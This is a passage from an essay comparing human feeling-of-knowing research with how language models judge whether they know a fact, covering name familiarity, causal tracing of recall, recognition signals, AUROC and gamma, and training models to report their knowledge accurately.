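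Contributors to large technical reports come closer to being names that a model has seen without learning facts about them. Li and Shi asked models about people in the long contributor list of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety testing. Public text contained little else about many of them. The average model gave a creditable fact about only 9% of the people, and models that finished training after the document appeared did no better than earlier ones (4% against 5%). So seeing a name in a list doesn't give a model facts about the person. It is harder to tell whether it makes the model more likely to invent them, because a refusal and an invented biography both score zero. Li and Shi say that the more cautious of the later models refused, which suggests that a bare mention is not enough to prompt a claim, but a single list is very little exposure.

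### Giving a model names without facts

To separate familiarity from knowledge, an experimenter has to control how often a name appears in a model's training and, independently, whether the relevant fact appears at all. HalluLens and NameRank both study models without changing their training. Park and colleagues added training, but they taught their model facts along with the questions. Wang and colleagues changed what a surname implied without changing how often a name appeared.

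An experiment on language models could be modeled on Metcalfe and colleagues' word lists, in which some cues appeared twice with unrelated targets. An experimenter could invent 1,000 people, name them by randomly combining first names and surnames, and randomly divide them into five groups of 200. The model would then train on documents that mention some people 20 times and others 400 times. For two of the groups, exactly 20 documents per person would state the person's birthplace, so it would appear equally often for people with few mentions and people with many.

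The remaining mentions should come from attendance lists, acknowledgements and similar texts, with the neighbouring names chosen at random, so that the model can't link a person to any place or profession. The exception would be one group, whose 400 mentions would include plenty of other facts, such as each person's job and the instrument they play, but never a birthplace. This group copies the case of Karpathy, about whom Haiku had learned a good deal but not the titles of his papers.

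The experimenter would then train the model to say "I don't know", using questions about a separate set of people, and ask it where each of the 1,000 people was born. The table shows the share of questions the model might answer under each of three accounts. The numbers are invented to show the pattern.

| What the training documents contain | If name familiarity decides | If available content decides | If a direct check for the fact decides |
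|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mentions, no birthplace | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 400 bare mentions, no birthplace | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 400 mentions with other facts, no birthplace | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| 20 mentions, birthplace in all 20 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 400 mentions, birthplace in 20 | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The first two rows matter most because the model has no birthplace to retrieve in either. If it answers more questions about the people with 400 bare mentions, familiarity has raised the claim to know. The third row separates the familiarity account from the content account, because only the content account predicts that other facts about a person will make the model more likely to name a birthplace. Real results would probably be less clear-cut. A two-stage account like Koriat and Levy-Sadot's predicts that bare mentions will raise the answer rate somewhat and that other facts will raise it further.

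Two checks would make the result easier to trust. First, the experimenter could force the model to name a birthplace for everyone. If there are 50 equally common birthplaces, the model should be right about 2% of the time for people whose birthplace was not in its training data. A higher figure would mean that some information had leaked in. Second, the experimenter could measure the recognition signal at the end of each name. If the signal is no stronger after 400 bare mentions than after 20, the training has failed to make the names familiar, and the answer rates can't test the account. A stronger signal would also answer the objection that such signals merely detect stored facts.

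The training in saying "I don't know" could produce the effect by itself. In ordinary text, people who are mentioned often also tend to have many facts written about them, so a model can learn to abstain correctly by relying on familiarity alone. To test this, researchers could run the experiment twice, once with training examples in which frequent names usually come with the fact and once with examples in which frequency and knowledge are unrelated. If bare mentions raise the answer rate only in the first version, the model has learned to rely on familiarity because it predicted knowledge during training, much as it did for the people practising arithmetic problems.

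Groups of 200 names are large enough to detect an effect like the one in the table, but not one as small as Hanczakowski and colleagues found in people. An experimenter would need about 1,400 names in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 33% and 38%. That many names are easy to invent. The experimenter should also repeat the training several times, because two copies of a model trained on the same documents in a different order may not behave alike.

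## Does the judgment come before the fact is looked up?

Training a model on bare mentions of a name could show that familiarity is enough to make it claim knowledge, but it wouldn't show when the model makes the judgment. In people, Reder places the judgment before the search, while Koriat places it after the search has begun. Psychologists test this with reaction times and deadlines, but neither works for a single pass through a language model, because the model runs all its layers whether or not it has the answer.

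### What counts as earlier in a model

Two things can play the part of time in a model: how deep a layer is, and how many tokens the model has written.

Within one forward pass, activity at one layer can affect only higher layers, at the same token or, through attention, at later tokens. A signal at layer 9 of a name can therefore influence layer 18 of the last token in the question, but a signal that first appears at layer 25 of the name can't, even though the name comes earlier in the sentence.

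When a model writes a token, that token enters at the bottom layer, so whatever the model computed in its top layers can then affect its bottom layers through the token it chose. A model that writes "Canberra" and then rates its confidence has produced the answer before the rating. But a model that gives its rating first may also have already retrieved the answer internally, in the layers it ran before writing the rating.

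### How a model looks up a fact

In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact, such as the city that contains the Space Needle. They ran the model normally and saved its internal vectors. Then they added noise to the name, which usually made the model answer incorrectly, and restored the saved vectors one at a time to see which brought the correct answer back.

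Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 of the name's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward networks. Restoring vectors in the top layers of the prompt's last token also raised the probability, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there.

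In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact gets from the name to the end of the prompt. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, and stopped the last token from attending to particular earlier tokens over several layers at a time. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the name in the middle and upper layers, and by 35–45% when they blocked attention to the rest of the prompt in lower layers. So the last token first receives information about what kind of fact is wanted, and then the fact itself from the name.

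By that stage, the vector at "Iron Man" most favours words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Across many names, nearly half of the 50 most favoured words appear on Wikipedia in connection with the subject.

A language model looks up a fact in two steps. It gathers facts about an entity at the tokens of its name, then extracts one of them for the answer. A judgment could come between these steps.

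### A gate before extraction

In Ferrando and colleagues' study, the recognition signal seems to come roughly before the fact is looked up. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the latents' separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Some latents in the lower layers worked for certain kinds of name, and some in the middle layers worked for players, films, cities and songs. Two of the main extraction heads are much higher, in layers 18 and 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and the head in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

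These heads attend more to names the model has facts about. An attention head gives each token *j* a weight

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ),

where the score *s*ⱼ measures how well a vector computed at the last token (the query) matches one computed at token *j* (the key). Suppose a name scores 2 and ten other tokens score 0. The name then gets 42% of the head's attention. If something lowers its score to 0, it gets 9%, and the head copies much less from it.

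Ferrando and colleagues suspected that the recognition signal changes the key. They steered the model at the name's last token, using about a quarter or less of the strength they had used to change refusals. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to known names, and adding the known-entity latent increased attention to unknown names. They then used 100 prompts to compare each latent with ten random ones. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

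| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The obvious exception is the top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B, although the second-best one in that model passed nine of ten comparisons.

This looks like a gate in front of retrieval, much as Reder proposed for people, because the model extracts less information from an unfamiliar name. But the experiment shows what the signal can do when researchers alter it, and Che and Li found that swapping these latents' natural values had no clear effect on whether models abstained. A person who decides not to search can also move on to the next question, whereas the model saves no computation because it still runs the extraction heads and only changes where they attend.

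The recognition signal also seems to form while the model is gathering facts or just afterwards, rather than before. In Gemma, it appears at layer 9 of 26, about 35% of the way up. Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect on recall at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, about 31% of the way up. Both are at the last token of the name, though relative depth is only a rough guide across models. The signal could reflect how much the model has gathered, which would make it closer to Koriat's accessibility than to Reder's familiarity.

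Some recognition may happen even earlier. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports strong effects of attention at the name's last token in the first layers of GPT-J, and suggests that the model is combining the pieces of the name and recognising it. This early step would be a better candidate for familiarity without retrieving facts, but nobody seems to have shown that it affects whether a model answers.

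### A later report

Fu and colleagues used causal tracing on a different output, the "yes" or "no" that ordinary Qwen2.5 models gave when asked whether they could answer a question. They added noise to the name, then restored the activity layer by layer to see where the original answer returned. It returned most strongly about two-thirds of the way through the layers, in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also tried six wordings of the request on 40 questions, and the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28, even when the model had to reply with a number or a letter.

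Meng and colleagues had located factual recall about a third of the way up the model's layers, so Fu and colleagues suggest that the model judges the state of its knowledge separately from recalling the fact. The difference in depth is not strong evidence for this.

The comparison is between a peak for one kind of output and only the lower of the two peaks for factual recall. Factual recall also has a late peak at the end of the prompt, where a "yes" or "no" must also be produced. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both factual recall peaks in four newer models, including one from the Qwen family.

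Fu and colleagues' more detailed traces show a similar two-part pattern. When the model had answered correctly and said "yes", the tokens of the question mattered most in the early and middle layers, and the tokens at the end of the prompt mattered mainly in the last third of the layers. They also found that training Qwen2.5-7B on facts changed its lower and middle layers more, while training it on the judgment mostly changed its upper layers. This is some evidence of separate processes, but learning when to say "yes" may mostly change how the model converts information into an output. Fu and colleagues warn that the locations depend on the prompt and the intervention.

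| Event | Token | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest effect on recall, GPT-2 XL | End of name | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Recognition signal peaks, Gemma 2 2B | End of name | 9 of 26 | 35% |
| Extraction heads, Gemma 2 2B | End of prompt | 18 and 20 of 26 | 69% and 77% |
| "Can you answer?" judgment returns, Qwen2.5-7B | Mainly end of prompt | 20–21 of 28 | 71–75% |

The two results are compatible because an early signal at the name could influence both extraction and a later report. Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiment supports a link between the signal and the report, because changing the signal also shifted the model's answer to "Are you sure you know…?", though only slightly in one direction. But the report appears at about the same depth as extraction, so it could also depend on the extracted fact.

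Ferrando and colleagues found another signal that comes before the answer but isn't tied to the name. In an older Gemma chat model, the activation of one latent at a marker just before the reply predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of .73. In ordinary text, the same latent responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. So a model may give a wrong answer even when its activations already indicate that a mistake is likely.

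### Ratings before and after an answer

The order is clearer when a model rates an answer it has already given. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked how confident it was in each answer. They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when asked or earlier.

The model's rating changed when it was steered at the line break right after the answer, most strongly in layers 21–25. The request for a rating comes later, so the model must form the assessment without being asked. Steering at the token just before the answer had no effect, even though the model predicts the answer's first word from that token.

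They then blocked attention between particular tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

- Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 22–28.
- Blocking the rating token's attention to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30–36.
- Blocking the rating token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

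Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, then to the rating. The rating comes after retrieval, but it reflects confidence in an answer the model has already given, not a feeling of knowing.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of rating from nine models on 100 problems involving text, code and images. Each model first gave a gut feeling from 0 to 1 about whether it knew the answer, under instructions not to calculate, work through steps or give a partial answer. It then solved the problem and rated its confidence in the solution. The table shows how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones for seven of the models.

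| Model | AUROC before solving | AUROC after solving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | .82 | .74 |
| Trinity | .81 | .77 |
| GPT-OSS | .76 | .87 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | .75 | .83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .72 | .76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .66 | .76 |
| Gemma 4 | .53 | .66 |

The second rating was better in five of the seven, as expected if solving a problem provides useful evidence. But with only 100 problems, an AUROC has a standard error of about .05, so the smaller differences could be chance. Trinity solved only four problems, which makes its figures close to meaningless. The second rating also wasn't independent of the first, because the model had its first rating in context while it worked.

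Most of the first ratings were well above chance, so a model doesn't need to write out a solution to make a useful prediction. It may still have retrieved facts before judging, because the instructions could stop it from writing down steps but not from extracting facts in its upper layers. Koriat and Levy-Sadot had a similar difficulty with people, whose fastest judgments still showed signs of what had come to mind. The models could also have relied on how hard each type of problem looked.

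One example does resemble a judgment of familiarity. The task was to write a short program that reports whether someone has raised only the left hand, only the right, or neither of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its chances of success at .30, wrote a correct program, and then rated its confidence at .99. Cao and colleagues think the first rating was low because the model was judging whether it knew that particular problem, not whether it could solve one like it.

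In Reder's account, an early judgment determines whether people search their memory, but the models' first ratings had no consistent effect on how much reasoning they wrote. When their rating was high, Anthropic's models often wrote less, while several open models wrote more.

### Blocking the look-up

A more direct test would be to take names that Gemma 2 2B has facts about, disable its extraction heads until it can no longer give those facts, and then prompt it with "Can you answer this question?" If it still output "yes", the judgment wouldn't depend on extraction.

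Geva and colleagues blocked all attention from the end of the prompt to the name. That would be too crude here, because a judgment formed at the name also has to reach the end of the prompt and may take the same route as the fact. A better test would disable only the heads that carry facts and compare the effect with that of disabling the same number of other heads.

Some answer-like content would remain even then. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that promote plausible answers based on the relation, almost regardless of the name. For example, when the question asks which sport someone plays, they promote a list of sports. If the model still answered "yes", the experimenter would need to disable these heads too, to test whether the judgment depended on them.

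A second intervention could disable the early feed-forward networks at the name's last token, since Geva and colleagues found that these networks are mainly responsible for gathering facts. The table shows the model's expected responses to known names under three accounts.

| What the experimenter disables | If recognition of the name decides | If the gathered facts decide | If the extracted fact decides |
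|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extraction heads | Yes | Yes | No |
| Early feed-forward networks at the name | Yes | No | No |

The last row would be the hardest to interpret. A "yes" would be good evidence that recognition is enough, provided the model's answer for unknown names was still "no". A "no" could mean that the judgment depends on gathered facts, or that disabling several layers of networks stopped the model from recognising the name.

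## How often the signal misleads people and models

A judgment based on familiarity can still be right most of the time. People usually learn facts about a thing by encountering it repeatedly, so someone who finds a composer's name familiar is more likely to know what he wrote. Familiarity is similarly informative in language models, because names that appear often in their training data tend to appear alongside more facts. Koriat likewise argues that judgments based on remembered fragments succeed because most of the fragments are correct.

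Familiarity misleads people when it comes from something unrelated to the word they are trying to remember. In the second experiment by Hanczakowski and colleagues on background photographs, students' average feeling-of-knowing rating was 36 with a new background and 45 with one they had seen beforehand. They later recognised almost the same share of the missing words in both cases, 39% with a new background and 40% with a familiar one.

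### Putting people and models on one scale

Studies of people mostly report gamma, the rank correlation between judgments and success, and studies of models mostly report AUROC. Both compare pairs of questions, one with a successful outcome and one without. If the successful question has the higher rating in *C* pairs, the lower rating in *D* pairs and the same rating in *T* pairs, then

AUROC = (*C* + *T*/2) / (*C* + *D* + *T*).

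The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a researcher moves a cut-off down the rating scale and plots the share of successes above it against the share of failures above it. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half.

With a yes-or-no outcome and no ties, AUROC is just *C*/(*C* + *D*), so

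gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*) = 2 × AUROC − 1.

Koriat's first letter experiment gave an average gamma of .55, which corresponds to an AUROC of .775. Fu and colleagues report an AUROC of .688, which corresponds to a gamma of .376, for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions before any extra training.

The human figure is less reliable than it looks because Koriat reduced each student's ratings to above or below that student's median, which creates many ties. If a student's ratings were above her median for 65% of the strings she recognised and 35% of those she didn't, her gamma would be .55 but her AUROC only .65. In Higham and Higham's invented data, cutting the scale from ten levels to two raises gamma slightly but lowers AUROC from .94 to .84.

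Researchers usually test people only on answers they have failed to recall but test models on every question, so even without ties, it would be a mistake to rank people above models on these numbers. Koriat's experiment is an exception because he collected ratings even when students reported all four letters. On unrecalled words alone, Hanczakowski and colleagues found average gammas between .00 and .23.

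Including the questions a person answered correctly can greatly raise the measured accuracy of her ratings, even when her memory and ratings stay the same. In an invented example, a person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives all 60 higher ratings than the rest. She later recognises 20 of the 40 answers she missed, and her ratings separate those 20 from the other 20 with an AUROC of .60 and a gamma of .20. On all 100 questions, her AUROC is (60 × 1 + 20 × .60)/80, or .90, and her gamma is .80.

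The outcomes also differ, because a person has to pick the answer out of a list, where guesses sometimes succeed, while a model usually has to produce it. Vuorre and Metcalfe note that researchers typically assume their measures don't depend on how well people do at the task. That assumption would make the comparison easier, but it is hard to take for granted.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by giving people and chatbots the same tasks and scoring them the same way. In the first study, 502 people predicted American football results. After making their predictions, they estimated that they would get 59% right, and they got 61%. Google's Bard estimated 66% and got 57%. This is the right kind of design, but the study doesn't measure a feeling of knowing, because the result of a future game can't be in memory.

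### False claims and false disclaimers

Fu and colleagues also measured how often the model's score wrongly indicated that it could answer a question, using .5 as the cutoff. On 1,000 trivia questions kept out of training, Qwen2.5-7B's score was above .5 for 68% of the questions it got wrong and .5 or lower for 12% of those it got right. After they trained the model, the figures were 43% and 18%. The counts below are calculated from those rates and the model's accuracy.

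| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 672 | 692 |
| Questions answered wrongly | 328 | 308 |
| Wrong, but the model claimed to know | 224 | 133 |
| Right, but the model said it didn't know | 82 | 127 |
| Share of claims to know that were false | 28% | 19% |

The training removed 91 false claims and added 45 false disclaimers, so misjudged questions fell from 306 to 260. Part of the improvement therefore came from greater caution. But AUROC also rose, from .688 to .809, so the model got better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

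The same training had the opposite effect on SelfAware, a set of questions that includes some with no answer. Of the questions the model got wrong, the share it claimed to know rose from 10% before training to 30% after. False disclaimers fell from 61% to 24%. A model's rate of false claims evidently depends a great deal on the questions.

Comparable rates for people are scarce, but Schacter's word-pair experiment allows a rough calculation. In the first session, his students had answered "yes, I would recognise it" for roughly 48% of the words they then failed to recognise, and "no" for about 37% of the words they did recognise. A week later, the figures were about 37% and 50%. These rates cover only words the students couldn't recall, so they don't show that people make fewer false claims than Qwen.

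### When a model learns new facts

Fu and colleagues found that training on new facts made judgments less accurate in six of seven models. One possible explanation is that the training makes many kinds of topics more familiar, including ones for which the model still lacks the answer. If so, false claims should increase, and false disclaimers should stay level or decrease.

| Model | AUROC | False claims, as a share of wrong answers | False disclaimers, as a share of right answers |
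|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | .52 → .50 | 28% → 1% | 85% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | .53 → .49 | 56% → 62% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | .74 → .52 | 8% → 18% | 68% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .72 → .68 | 51% → 36% | 20% → 39% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | .76 → .77 | 50% → 59% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | .82 → .79 | 62% → 73% | 8% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .67 → .63 | 81% → 70% | 16% → 25% |

Only three models fit the prediction (1.5B, 14B and 32B), and one of those is the model whose AUROC didn't fall. Three others changed in the opposite direction. They learned answers but became more likely to respond that they didn't know them.

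A further experiment looks more like the human illusion. Fu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B three successive batches of facts but trained its judgment only after the first. Its accuracy on questions outside the batches stayed at about 65%, while its false claims on those questions rose from 46% to 69% and then to 75%. People in Schunn and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also became more likely to claim an answer after extra exposure that hadn't taught them one.

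But nobody measured whether the questions had become more familiar to the model. Fine-tuning on thousands of answered questions could simply train a model to treat similar questions as ones it can answer. In another run, Fu and colleagues trained the 7B model in the standard way on 5,000 trivia answers. It then classed almost every question as one it could answer, while its accuracy on new questions fell from 67% to 55%. The same model became more reluctant in the table, so the details of the training seem to matter more than the new facts.

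### Training a model to know what it knows

Park and colleagues set out to improve the judgment directly. They asked each model a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether it knew the answer. Their measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people discriminate from how ready they are to say "yes":

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

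*H* is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and *F* is the same share for wrongly answered questions. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For Qwen2.5-7B, *H* was .48 and *F* was .24, so *d′* was −.05 + .70, or about .64 with unrounded values.

Park and colleagues trained the model by trial and error. In each of 750 rounds, they made 32 copies of the model, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and gave each copy 256 questions. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its claim about whether it knew the answer matched the outcome. They then shifted the model's weights towards the noise in the higher-scoring copies. Both points were necessary. When they rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything, which made its claims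 of ignorance correct.

The method raised *d′* in all five open models in the main comparison. Readers can calculate *F* and *H* from the published figures.

| Model | *d′* | Claimed to know, when wrong (*F*) | Claimed to know, when right (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | .20 → .93 | 50% → 23% | 58% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | .29 → 1.02 | 15% → 31% | 23% → 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .64 → .94 | 24% → 47% | 48% → 81% |
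| Gemma 3 4B | .04 → .92 | 19% → 33% | 20% → 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .20 → .89 | 12% → 39% | 17% → 73% |

Training made the models' judgments much more informative, but four of the five models made more false claims per wrong answer. Those four had been saying "no" to most questions, including many they could answer, and training made them say "yes" more often.

Three commercial models from 2025 had similar *d′* scores without this training: .94 for GPT 5.2, .95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and .68 for Gemini 3 Flash. They claimed to know 77%, 53% and 88%, respectively, of the questions they got wrong. Gemini answered 93% of the questions correctly, so its false claims came to only about 6% of all questions.

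Both groups tested the original Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the same trivia collection. Its AUROC was almost identical (.68 for Park and colleagues, .69 for Fu and colleagues), but it falsely claimed to know the answer 24% of the time in one study and 68% in the other. The wording of the prompts is a likely reason. Park and colleagues told the model to say "yes" only if it was sure, whereas Fu and colleagues asked whether it could answer correctly. The two groups also scored answers differently. A false-claim rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model was asked.

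Park and colleagues rely heavily on research on people for more than the measure. They cite work on cue familiarity to explain why they tested a model on fictional events. They also cite research in which people expected to remember words better when the print was larger. Because one format can produce an illusion of knowing, they checked whether the models' claims agreed with a separate test that allowed "I don't know" answers. Agreement between the two tests and the actual outcome rose from 35% to 55% in Qwen2.5-7B.

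Park and colleagues treat such heuristics as contamination to be removed until only real access to knowledge is left. This is an odd lesson to draw from the psychology, because in Reder's and Koriat's accounts the feeling of knowing is an inference from cues, with no purer judgment behind it. A model that passed all these controls would be closer to Hart's memory monitor than to people as most later researchers describe them. They also write that models remain below human standards, but they didn't test any people on the same questions.

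### What reduces false claims

Little direct evidence supports advising people to try to retrieve an answer before deciding whether they know it. In one condition of Koriat and Levy-Sadot's study, students had ten seconds to think. They were, if anything, more inclined to say they knew the answers on familiar subjects than students who decided at once. On deceptive questions, which mostly bring wrong answers to mind, a longer search can bring up more wrong information.

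Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, found that the accuracy of the fragments people reported was related to whether they later recognised the answer. Their feeling-of-knowing ratings predicted recognition on only some trials. This suggests that people should examine what they have retrieved, but the study had 26 participants and didn't test whether this helps. In *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session*, all participants had to say whether they could retrieve a picture before they rated their feeling of knowing, so the experiment can't show whether trying to retrieve it first helped.

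Hiding the question when people decide has slightly better support. In the last of the seven experiments on "don't know" responses, a familiar cue made almost no difference once it was out of view. But this is only one experiment, and it showed that familiarity had less effect, not that answers were more accurate.

Attempting an answer first does seem to improve models' judgments. Qwen2.5-7B judged its mathematics far better after seeing its own working, though by the end it was rating a finished answer. In the last stage of Fu and colleagues' training, the model writes brief reasoning about a trivia question before it states whether it can answer. False claims fell from 48% to 43% at this stage, in a single run.

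The reasoning may not deserve the credit, because the same stage also introduced rewards and penalties. The main ones were 2 points for claiming to know and being right, −2 for claiming to know a question it couldn't answer, −1 for disclaiming one it could, and 0.5 for a justified disclaimer. If *p* is the chance that the model can answer, and it answers correctly whenever it can, claiming to know pays better when

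2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > −*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*),

which is true for any *p* above about .45. Under these rewards, a model that judged its chances perfectly would still make a fair number of false claims. A heavier penalty should reduce them, at the price of more false disclaimers.

The most striking result came from retraining the judgment whenever the model learned something. After the third batch of facts, the version with retrained judgment claimed to know the answer to 20% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 75% for the version whose judgment hadn't been retrained since the first batch. The difference in AUROC was much smaller (.80 against .75), so much of the gain probably came from a stricter standard for saying "yes". Fu and colleagues don't report how often the stricter version said "no" to questions it got right.

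A model that isn't learning new facts may not need Park and colleagues' method. EliCal, an existing technique that trains a model to express calibrated confidence, reached an AUROC of .81 on the original Qwen2.5-7B, matching the full method's score, although the model's accuracy fell from 67% to 62%. Refusal training is less dependable. When Park and colleagues applied R-tuning to a small Qwen model, its score on R-tuning's own measure of abstention rose from 15% to 93%, but *d′* fell from .44 to −.24.

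Developers could also require a higher score before the model answers, without changing the model itself. This works only if the model is more likely to be right when the score is higher. When Fu and colleagues tried it on the original Qwen3-8B, the model answered fewer questions and was no more accurate on those it did answer. After they trained its judgment, requiring a higher score did improve its accuracy.
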